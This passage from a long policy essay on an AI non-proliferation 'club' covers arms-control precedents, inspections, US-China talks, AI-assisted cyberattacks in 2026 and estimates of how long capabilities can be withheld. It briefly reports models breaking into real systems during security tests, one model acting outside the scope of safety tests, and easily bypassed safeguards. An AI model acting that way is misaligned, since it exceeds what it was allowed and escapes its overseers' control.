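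The NPT avoided this problem by leaving the five nuclear-weapon states alone, but an AI club might not work without inspecting its own members.

### The search for a precedent

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the major powers that agreed not to develop biological weapons already had a better weapon of mass destruction, the nuclear bomb. British analysts thought that germ weapons would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb", and such weapons could also harm the side that used them. They appealed mostly to poorer states, so the ban helped the great powers to stay ahead. The convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union later violated it flagrantly. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the powers signed without inspections because a violation would not have been a critical threat to them.

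The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans states from putting nuclear weapons into orbit. It restricts where they deploy weapons rather than what they develop, and other states can check compliance by observing objects in orbit. The superpowers had also largely given up on orbiting weapons by the time they signed.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences. Emery-Xu and colleagues see it as another limit on deployment, covering a technology that would not have changed the strategic balance, and note that the United States withdrew once missile defence began to look viable. This slightly understates the treaty, which also limited development, though of a technology that barely worked. Its fifth article banned the development and testing of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, and the two sides checked on each other by satellite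 for three decades.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a stronger precedent, and Emery-Xu and colleagues list it as one for international verification. It bans the development of chemical weapons, and international inspectors visit chemical plants in the United States, Russia and China. Great powers will evidently let foreign inspectors into private factories. However, these three could do without chemical weapons, because they had nuclear weapons and because poison gas is much less useful against troops with masks and protective suits. American law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

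The claim is consistent with all four cases, partly because it has so many conditions. Whenever great powers give up a weapon, a sceptic can say afterwards that the weapon can't have been very useful. Few technologies have been both powerful and irreplaceable, so the lack of a precedent for giving one up is weaker evidence than it seems.

The same history suggests that great powers might agree to keep private any AI model that helps amateurs make smallpox. They have no substitute for AI as a whole, but neither the United States nor China needs the public to have such a model. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, this limit would require them to give up little military power.

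### What an inspector would see

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why rivals build weapons when both could save money by agreeing not to. They argue that each side needs inspections to trust the other, but an inspection open enough to reassure a rival may also reveal secrets that the rival could use in a war.

In a simplified model, a deal is possible only if each side can show inspectors enough for them to catch cheating in time without endangering itself. A more powerful technology makes this harder because rivals need to discover cheating sooner, so inspectors must see more, and because the secrets are worth more, so states can safely show less. This would explain why the weapons that great powers have agreed to restrict have mostly been ones that mattered little to them.

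Iraq in the 1990s is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. UN inspectors needed access to almost every site to be sure that Saddam Hussein had no banned weapons, but American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on the security services that protected him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even though it had few banned weapons left to hide.

AI may fit the condition especially badly where it is used for hacking. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that cyber weapons get almost all their value from secrecy, whereas explosives are just as dangerous after an inspector has counted them. An inspector who learned which software flaws a military model had found could warn the intended victims to fix them. Data centres that do this work would therefore be among the last places either power would open to inspectors.

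Emery-Xu and colleagues go too far, though, when they write that major powers have been unwilling to allow invasive monitoring. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors kept watch outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both sides could replace the banned missiles with other kinds, so the treaty is consistent with the rule about substitutes. But the inspectors mainly needed to check what came out of the gate, which told them little about how the missiles worked. Similarly, counting the chips that enter a data centre reveals less than reading what the chips are working on.

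A promise not to publish weights needs even less inspection. If Moonshot published a forbidden model, the US government would know within hours without sending anyone to China. Inspectors would still help check promises that a member could break in secret, such as guarding its weights properly or not passing them to an ally.

### China inside the club or outside it

China officially objects to the idea of an exclusive club. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

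An offer of privileged membership might end this objection. China also condemned the NPT as discriminatory for years, but in 1992 it joined as one of the five privileged members. It qualified because it had tested a bomb in 1964, before the treaty's cut-off date.

China would give up more than the United States by joining an AI club, because it would have to stop its own companies from publishing some of their models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, written just before the September summit, notes that Washington and Beijing have different priorities, politics and business models. According to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026), Chinese companies have done much to drive open-source AI, while American companies such as Anthropic keep their models closed and charge for them. Publishing suits a country that is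 short of chips, because foreign users run the models on their own hardware. If the club banned publication, American companies could still sell access abroad, but Chinese companies would lose their easiest way of winning users.

Beijing would presumably want something in return, most obviously an end to the chip controls. It also has its own reasons to be careful. Criminals in China can download a dangerous model as easily as anyone else, and the German Marshall Fund lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that have acted outside the intended scope of safety tests.

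If China stayed outside and its companies kept publishing their models, the club could withhold an ability only until a Chinese laboratory matched it. Based on the gaps measured in late 2026, that would take a few months, or longer if American companies had held the original model back. Tighter chip controls might lengthen the delay, but they would give China more reason to stay out. It would also be hard for Washington to restrict chips while offering them as a reason to join.

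A narrower agreement might be easier to reach. Chinese companies could keep publishing most of their models and withhold only those above some level of dangerous skill, as *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes for virology. Their business would suffer much less at first. But general models tend to pick up dangerous skills along with useful ones, so the rule would probably cover more models every year.

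### A longer lead first?

The Trump administration has mostly treated an American lead in AI as the best protection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump wrote on social media that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In early October, he also rejected calls to cooperate with Beijing on safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

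A reasonable argument for extending the lead before making a deal is that a country far ahead can slow down without losing its lead, has more to offer the other side, and is in less danger if the other side cheats.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that verified limits make the competitors more equal, so the leader gives up more than its rival does. The further ahead the leader is, the harder it becomes to compensate it for that loss. They think a deal might be easiest before any country gets too far ahead, while there is still some uncertainty about who would win.

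They also warn that leaders misjudge their advantage. President Truman insisted that the Soviets would "never" build a bomb, although the physicist Robert Oppenheimer argued that they soon would. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own range of chips. His claim is far more cautious than Truman's and may be right, but if it is wrong, Washington will have waited too long.

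The Cold War supports the parity view for limits on the powers' own weapons. In 1946 the United States had the only bombs and could not win agreement to its plan for international control. The first agreed limits on missile launchers came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. But the superpowers signed the NPT in 1968, when the United States still had about three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, because neither wanted more nuclear states, whatever the balance between them. Who is ahead might therefore matter less for a club that leaves its members' own development alone. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Coe and Vaynman's view that the superpowers colluded to uphold the treaty, and add that this may not work as well in a world with several great powers.

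It is also unclear what parity would mean. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but the best published Chinese models are only months behind the best American models on sale. Governments can therefore find a measure to support either waiting or making a deal.

### What governments agreed in 2026

The United States and China took part in several AI agreements in 2026, none of which committed them to deny anything to anyone else.

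| Agreement | Parties | Denial | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEC statements on open-source AI, July | 21 economies, including the US and China | None | None |
| Incident channel and dialogue, September | US and China | None | None |
| White House accord, 29 September | Trump and leaders of six US companies | None | Voluntary outside audits |
| Shenzhen summit, November | US and China | None | None |

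In an official statement from 24 July, the high-level AI forum of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of governments around the Pacific, encourages APEC members to support open-source models that "employ strong security assurance". Open source is also one of the five areas of a joint statement that ministers issued in Chengdu the day before (APEC, 2026). Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint quoted by The News International, sees the phrase about security as useful to governments that are wary of open models but want to test and use them. The phrase could also become the basis for a rule against publishing dangerous models, but the statement sets no threshold, and overall it favours the spread of models that a club would want to limit. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 four days after the ministers met.

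In September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the US and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, with a meeting due in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident. It is therefore unclear whether either side would have to report a stolen model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

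The new channel is still a plausible first step. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, five years before they signed the NPT, and the German Marshall Fund argues that talks now could prepare for more serious coordination later. Like the hotline, though, the new channel doesn't commit either side to a later agreement.

Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists the signatories of the 29 September accord as Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, so the accord is not an agreement between governments. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a committee on each company's board to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre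 expansion* (2026), the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A company could pass that test and still guard its model weights badly or publish a dangerous model.

Even so, the accord contains the only outside checks listed in the table. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that governments will accept monitoring of companies more easily than monitoring of their own programmes, and that they might leave it to a third party trusted by their rivals. If auditors also checked how well companies secure their model weights, and China arranged something similar for its companies, the American and Chinese governments would each have some evidence to show the other. For now, the American auditors report to the companies' own boards.

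Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Later in the same interview, he described the agreement as covering only the launch of major military operations. An army could keep to this narrower version and still let AI choose individual targets. The account by China's state news agency Xinhua, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), doesn't mention a military agreement. It quotes Xi only as calling for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

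If Bessent's account is right, this is a norm of use, the second component of NPT+, and the two powers have started on rules for those who hold the technology without agreeing to keep it from anyone else. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their dispute over chips continued. The latest American restrictions took effect on the day of the meeting, four days after Washington and its partners signed a supply-chain pact that excludes China.

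### What the excluded countries would get

Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that countries would tolerate a club unless people could benefit from the technology without receiving it or its dangerous inputs. AI meets this condition fairly well in one respect, since a hospital can use a model that runs on somebody else's servers. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Stafford and Trager, who find that formal guarantees to share the benefits can persuade some weaker states to drop out of a race. Countries that fear a better-armed neighbour might also want a promise of military protection.

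A modest offer would be cheap. If 10,000 agents need 1,600 chips, as guessed earlier, and each chip costs $3 an hour, the agents would cost about $42 million a year. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as 42,000 full-time employees. The club could give this to each of 100 countries for $4.2 billion a year, a small fraction of the hundreds of billions that American technology companies are spending on AI infrastructure. But the equivalent of 42,000 workers would make little difference to a country the size of Nigeria. Giving each of the 100 countries a million agents would cost about $420 billion a year at the same prices.

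The club would also have to offer more than countries can already get for free. In 1968 no government could get a reactor for free, but today any government can download Kimi K3 and run it without permission. A foreign API has to be considerably better than the free model to be worth the risk that its provider will switch it off. If China joined the club and its companies stopped publishing their best models, the club's offer would look better, but the excluded countries would also lose their main alternative.

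Many developing countries want a say in the rules too. In September, The Straits Times reported that developing countries had called at the UN for a larger role in shaping AI, and that Singapore had proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. The American government's rejection of global governance leaves little room for this. China's proposals give more attention to developing countries, and those countries can use Chinese companies' free models immediately.

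Any club would also need a rule for admitting new members. The NPT used a cut-off date, which shut India out. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that institutions tend to reflect the balance of power at their founding and lose support as that balance shifts, which could happen much faster with AI. A fixed date would exclude countries that might have leading developers within a few years. Admitting any country that reached a certain level of AI capability would avoid this, but would give every country near that level a reason to race to reach it.

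## Would it be better to prepare for the spread than to try to prevent it?

Governments might need years to agree on a club, and more years to build the inspections or chip locks that would support it. Meanwhile, anyone can download models only months behind the best ones on sale. Some researchers therefore think governments should expect dangerous abilities to spread and concentrate on limiting the damage attackers can do with them.

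### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time available to prepare for the spread an "adaptation buffer". A dangerous ability usually appears first in a few expensive models whose developers keep the weights private, and reaches everyone else months or years later. In between, defenders have a fairly good idea of what attackers will soon be able to do.

The buffer can open before any model has the ability, if somebody can clearly see it coming. AI companies watch for this with "uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already opened. A buffer closes once attackers can easily get the ability, whether from a published model, a stolen one or one they train themselves.

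Toner would lengthen buffers by forecasting abilities earlier and by limited non-proliferation, such as keeping new frontier models private for a while. Suppose hospitals need 24 months to replace their weakest computer systems. If a forecast gives them six months' warning of a new hacking ability, and open models match that ability six months after it appears, the hospitals have 12 months to prepare and are exposed for the next 12. Delaying the open models by a year would close the gap, provided the hospitals started work at the first warning. If they didn't, they would face the same attacks a year later.

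For cybersecurity, Toner suggests a large programme to teach the operators of essential services, such as power grids, what to expect and help them change their practices. Governments could also encourage companies to use the best models to build defensive tools, so that common software includes these tools before attackers get equally good models. And they could plan how the economy would recover from a major attack.

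Toner's suggestions for biosecurity include checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring disease more closely. She would also fund treatments that work against many pathogens, and factories that can increase vaccine production quickly. She is not a biosecurity expert and offers the list only as a sketch, but Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar case in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A would-be bioterrorist with good instructions still needs materials, special equipment and practical skill, and governments can make all of these harder to get, whichever model or textbook the instructions came from.

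### What lasting denial would require

Officials who tried to keep a fixed level of AI capability from everyone indefinitely would have to watch more people every year and would achieve less, as in Toner's thought experiment about uranium. She expects a serious attempt to be "both ineffective and freedom-damaging".

Kapoor and Narayanan add that denial is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If a breakthrough made training cheap, as they warn it could, the protection would disappear everywhere at once, and a society that had counted on it would have few other defences. They would rather spread defences across software companies, hospitals, schools, DNA suppliers and local governments, so that no single failure removes them all.

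They also expect enforcement to escalate. They consider testing models before release and controlling chip exports fairly modest steps, but think neither keeps a dangerous ability from the public for long. A government determined to keep it from the public would go on to license each release, restrict open weights and even limit API access. It might eventually decide which AI research people may publish.

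Events in 2026 partly support this. When Kapoor and Narayanan were writing, the American executive order on voluntary testing was still a rumour. In the month the order came out, the government also made Anthropic withdraw two models. But the withdrawal lasted only 19 days, and the government has since dropped its export category for model weights, so escalation doesn't seem to be automatic.

Kapoor and Narayanan's historical example is encryption. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed back doors so that it could read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. This precedent is less reassuring than it sounds, because encryption mainly protects the people who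 use it, while a model that finds software flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders. They themselves mention that terrorism with dynamite led Americans to accept more government surveillance.

### Could restricting open weights make people less safe?

Gomes argues that preparing for the spread could be better than trying to prevent it if governments offer nothing in place of the models they restrict. People who need AI would turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers and smuggled chips, and regulators would see less of what they do. Countries without their own models would also depend more on foreign companies.

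The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had banned. That shows how people get around an office rule, but many such tools run on a provider's servers, where the provider can still watch for misuse. Gomes also mentions a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, but this is evidence about chip controls, not weights. Regulators already can't see someone who runs a downloaded model at home, so a ban on new open models can't make that person harder to see.

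The argument is more convincing when applied to defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that anyone has been able to download "fuzzers" for years. These programs feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs and find flaws on a scale no human could match. Yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because a software company can examine its own code more closely than an outsider can. Open models could help defenders in the same way, for example at a hospital that can't send patient data to a foreign server. If governments restricted these models, attackers could keep their old copies while law-abiding defenders lost access to new ones.

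Gomes still wants to govern open models. Governments could subsidise monitored cloud services, so that fewer people have a reason to go elsewhere. Gomes would also let weights circulate, but new chips would record large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines and report regularly to an authority. Older chips would escape these rules for years. Gomes compares this delay to the Montreal Protocol's gradual phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals. The comparison is weak because each old refrigerator did little damage to the ozone layer, whereas a single old server can run a dangerous model.

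### The attacks of autumn 2026

For some kinds of hacking, the buffer had run out by the autumn of 2026. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined software that security professionals use for simulated attacks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

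The same officials found that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike describes an attacker who asked an AI agent to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina, without telling it how. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and used an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider slip commands to a database through something like a website's search box. Programmers have known how to prevent such flaws for more than 20 years.

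Japan's figures suggest how quickly such attacks may have multiplied. The table gives the number of reports of personal data breaches through unauthorised access, from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), with daily averages added.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
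| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate rose fivefold from September to October. In those 16 days, the commission received about two-thirds as many reports as in the whole previous financial year, when it received 1,256 (Xinhua, *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April*, 2026).

These numbers are provisional. A company and its contractor may both report the same incident, so one breach at a supplier with many clients could account for many of the reports. On the other hand, the numbers exclude banks and telecoms companies. The commission doesn't record how many of the attackers used AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, but the timing alone can't prove this.

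A Reuters survey of 16 security companies also found increases in breaches of 30% to 100%, according to Kobie's *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (2026). Some of the companies were turning victims away, although others disagreed that the industry was struggling to keep up. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports that the Israeli company Sygnia reached capacity on 29 October, when a client in Asia reported a breach.

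The British finding supports the case for preparation because it means that effective defences already exist. But the victims had years to adopt them. A longer buffer does not help an organisation that ignores it, and it is unclear why the next warning would work better than the previous ones. One possible reason is that carelessness has become riskier. The NCSC officials note that AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Johnson reports that Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears away the brush.

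The finding may also be too optimistic about what good practice can do. The NCSC can only assess attacks that somebody noticed, and the current tools are easy to detect. A quieter attack through an unknown flaw would be less likely to come to its attention.

Controls on new models would not have prevented many of these attacks. Loui says older open models, with safeguards that are easy to overcome, worked well enough for many attackers. Much of the new danger came from the software around the models, which directs them and keeps track of their progress. Toner had warned that new techniques might suddenly make models that had already spread much better at hacking. When that happens, a buffer can end with almost no warning, and neither chip controls nor guarded weights can restore it.

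Supporters of non-proliferation can fairly reply that attackers have these models only because developers published them. If attackers had only resold access, providers could at least find and close some of the accounts.

### When a few months are not enough

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said AI would transform hacking within months, not years (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre puts the start of the rise in UK cyberattacks in September, so organisations that first heard of the danger from the alliance had about three months to prepare.

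Software makers have used AI to find and fix flaws very quickly. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. But a hospital or power company then has to install the fixes on machines it can't easily switch off. Johnson mentions outages in the United States that seem to have come partly from such widespread patching. Attackers can also learn from published fixes where the flaws were, as the test of GLM 5.3 on Firefox demonstrated. Releasing so many fixes could therefore protect organisations that install them quickly and leave slower ones worse off.

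Letting AI do more of the defending might help. Nouri (*To defend against malicious AI*, 2025) proposes a "digital immune system" of models that learn how a power grid or DNA laboratory normally behaves and respond to anything unusual before people notice it. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks defenders can't yet rely on this. Martin (*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026) explains that an attacker's model gets immediate feedback on whether a break-in has worked, and the attacker loses little if it fails. A defender's model works on live systems, often without clear feedback on whether it has succeeded, and may shut down the service it is protecting. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it.

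Such people are already overworked. In late October, *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) described defenders struggling with false alarms as well as real attacks. Nouri agrees that small utilities, schools and local governments would need public support to use defensive AI at all.

Another buffer has since begun. On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned all organisations to reconsider their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built, and that the NCSC wants organisations to install fixes within hours. If open models follow after the six to seven months that Epoch AI measured for hacking, anyone could download a model with similar abilities by the middle of 2027. Few hospitals could rebuild their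 computer systems by then. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk, and that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

A new pathogen could be harder still to prepare for. Pfizer and BioNTech took nearly 11 months to get from the published genome of the Covid-19 virus to the first authorisation of their vaccine, which was exceptionally fast. Spreading defences across society is also less reassuring against a contagious disease, because one that gets past one country's controls can reach every other country, whereas a hospital with poor computer security mostly endangers its own patients.

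Emery-Xu and colleagues would limit this kind of technology to a few actors. The lack of a defence makes each month of delay more valuable and gives governments a stronger reason to stop developers from publishing such a model, but it doesn't make the restrictions any easier to enforce.

### AI that acts on its own

Toner doesn't claim that adaptation would protect people from losing control of AI. Societies have long dealt with criminals who use new tools, but they have never had to deal with machines more capable than themselves.

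Better security would still help a little. During the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real computer systems during security tests. Martin reports that most of them used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. Ordinary precautions would presumably have stopped some of them, but a much more capable system might get in despite those precautions.

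The danger of losing control comes mainly from the most advanced systems, so Toner's objections to restricting a fixed capability don't apply to it. For example, she considers security features in chips potentially promising for checking compliance with agreements between the United States and China, but not for stopping terrorists.

### Where the two camps agree

Both camps would keep a dangerous new model private for a time while they strengthen defences. Kapoor and Narayanan accept testing before release because it could give defenders a head start. Toner found that many supporters of non-proliferation want only a delay of a year or two. Nouri treats defensive AI as an addition to export controls and safeguards in models, not a replacement for them.

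If the time runs out while some hospitals are still unprepared, supporters of indefinite denial would tighten the restrictions, whereas Toner would let the ability spread and keep working on the defences.

Delaying the spread is also politically easier than the preparation the delay is meant to allow. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that an American president can impose restrictions alone and that a few AI companies bear most of the burden. Preparation needs new laws, money from Congress and cooperation between many agencies, which the federal government has been bad at providing. A government could easily restrict a model for a year without using that time to prepare.

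## When is a club enough, and when does it need monitoring or physical control?

The answer depends on which danger the club's members want to prevent. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the value of non-proliferation for AI may come down to three questions, none of which they thought anyone could answer in 2024:

- Can the world enjoy the benefits of AI without receiving the technology or its dangerous inputs?
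- Does AI make possible large-scale destruction that nobody can defend against?
- Will the incentives to take dangerous risks stay high as AI improves?

Because models spread easily, a government also has to ask how much hardware the dangerous use needs and whether the weights are already public.

### What late 2026 suggests about the three questions

Outsiders can already get many of the benefits through paid access. But a club can withhold the dangerous inputs only while advanced AI needs special chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn in a footnote that if a system needs relatively few of these chips, states might use ordinary processors instead. These processors are less effective for AI, but a club could hardly withhold them because whole economies depend on them.

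Their opening example on destruction comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina. Its researchers used AI to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within hours. Some were known poisons such as the nerve agent VX, and many others were predicted to be far more toxic. This shows that a small company can do dangerous research with few resources. Defence may still be possible, since somebody would have to make and spread the poison, and masks and protective suits exist. A contagious pathogen is a more plausible example of a weapon that can't be defended against.

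Emery-Xu and colleagues would limit such weapons to a few actors, but they warn that partly successful denial can do more harm than good. A threatened state with little computing power may refuse to accept the "safety tax", which is whatever a developer gives up to make a system safe. The club would then slow that state's progress but make its model more dangerous.

Nuclear states had less incentive to take risks once extra warheads added little, and the NPT helped by limiting how many other nuclear states the superpowers had to arm against. Something similar could happen with AI if developers learned to make one class of systems reliably behave as intended, and riskier systems were only slightly more capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation might then be enough for safety.

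There is little sign of this yet, and the ease with which AI spreads makes it less likely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* points out that even models that run on home computers soon catch up with the frontier. A company therefore has to keep building better models to keep its advantage for long.

### How long can denial last?

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why dangerous abilities tend to appear first at a few large developers and then spread. As chips and algorithms improve, more people can afford to train a model of a given ability (the "access effect"), and the biggest spenders can train better models than before (the "performance effect"). In one of their examples, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a nearly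 fourfold drop each year.

A simple formula for the access effect estimates how long a club could keep an ability from outsiders. Suppose the ability costs C₀ when it first appears and the cost falls by a factor of g every year. After t years it costs C₀ ÷ gᵗ. An outsider who can spend C* can afford it when the two amounts are equal, which happens after

T = ln(C₀ ÷ C*) ÷ ln(g) years.

If the first model costs $100 million and the outsider can raise $1 million, the gap is a hundredfold. T is then 1.8 years if the cost falls 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for the price of a given benchmark score. It is 4.2 years if the cost falls threefold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms.

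The threefold figure is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws on the same research and gives a 90% confidence interval from 1.54-fold to 6.75-fold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.3-fold each year, which combines with a threefold gain from algorithms to cut the cost of training 3.9-fold. A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives a much higher figure, which one contributor to the discussion considers an overestimate.

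| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Basis | T for a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54-fold | Low end of the interval for algorithms | 10.7 years |
| 3-fold | Algorithms alone | 4.2 years |
| 3.9-fold | Algorithms and hardware | 3.4 years |
| 6.75-fold | High end of the interval for algorithms | 2.4 years |
| 13-fold | Price of a given benchmark score | 1.8 years |
| 60-fold | The LessWrong post | 1.1 years |

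T grows only with the logarithm of the gap, so making AI more expensive for outsiders has a limited effect. If export controls doubled the price outsiders pay for computing power, T would grow by about three months at g = 13 and by seven or eight months at g = 3. To gain a whole year, the club would have to multiply the gap by g.

The formula has serious limits. Benchmark prices don't measure hardware needs. The rate also varies with ability. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the models that scored highest on a science test, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group. Nobody has measured g for the ability to help make a pathogen.

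The formula also assumes that outsiders have to build the model themselves. Someone with a stolen or published copy pays only for a machine to run it, so C₀ drops from $100 million to perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars. The outsider with $1 million can afford that at once, so T is practically zero. Denial therefore lasts only until someone steals or publishes the model, or an outsider trains their own.

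So far, developers have often released open-weight models with a given capability before most criminals could afford to train their own. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models are six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. If costs fall threefold a year (g = 3), someone who waited seven months to train an equivalent model would still need more than half of the original developer's budget. Most criminals have far less than that, but they can download a model that a richer developer has released.

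### A danger that needs thousands of chips

Some dangerous uses of AI require a great deal of computing, such as monitoring a whole population or running 10,000 research agents (which might take 1,600 chips). A club can do a lot to limit these uses by withholding chips from outsiders, without inspecting its own members. An outsider who steals a model's weights still can't run it on the necessary scale. The performance effect also favours the club, because its members can use each improvement on many more chips than outsiders can.

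The club would need to add some monitoring, since outsiders can rent chips they can't buy. Cloud companies would have to know who their large customers are, and governments would need a register of chips and a list of big data centres. This would be intrusive for the companies but wouldn't affect most other computer users.

Monitoring has to start before the task fits on a cluster too small for inspectors to find. The formula can also estimate this deadline, with chips in place of dollars. According to estimates in the draft treaty discussed earlier, fewer than 100 chips may be very difficult to find. If a task takes 1,600 chips now and the requirement falls threefold a year, it will take fewer than 100 in two and a half years. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 145,000 chips for 100 days. Matching the resulting model would take fewer than 100 chips after 6.6 years at the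 same rate, or after about four years if the requirement fell sixfold a year.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors must either monitor more computing power over time or monitor a large amount from the start. Starting with a large amount seems safer, because small clusters are hardest to trace once their owners have bought the chips. But it means registering many owners who can't yet do anything dangerous, and they will object.

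Even with good monitoring, the club would fail if Huawei or another major chip maker stayed outside and supplied the excluded countries. This is a greater danger in the 2030s than in 2027.

### A secret model that runs on one server

Suppose a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen and runs on eight H100s, but only its developer has the weights. Withholding chips hardly helps, because too many people already have a suitable server, so the club has to protect the weights. It could do that for a time without inspecting training runs, provided every member with such a model guarded the weights well and did not publish them.

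The more members have such a model, the more important it is that they check each other's security. Suppose each member's copy of the weights has a 20% chance of leaking each year. (This figure is invented, since nobody outside the companies can estimate the real one.) A single member would then have a 39% chance of keeping the model secret for 4.2 years, and two members would have a 15% chance of both doing so. If better security cut the yearly risk to 2%, these chances would rise to 92% and 84%. A modest inspection of locks, staff and network connections could therefore achieve more than a large system for tracking chips.

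The club would also have to know who was using its models over the internet. When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, it required a licence before any foreign person could access them, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. A club that wanted to exclude foreigners and still serve its own citizens would need a working identity-check system before it gave such an order.

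All this has to be in place before the developer finishes training the model. Developers often discover what a model can do by testing it, and by then the weights can already be stolen. Tying the weights to approved chips would make a stolen copy less useful, but only if the developer did it before the theft.

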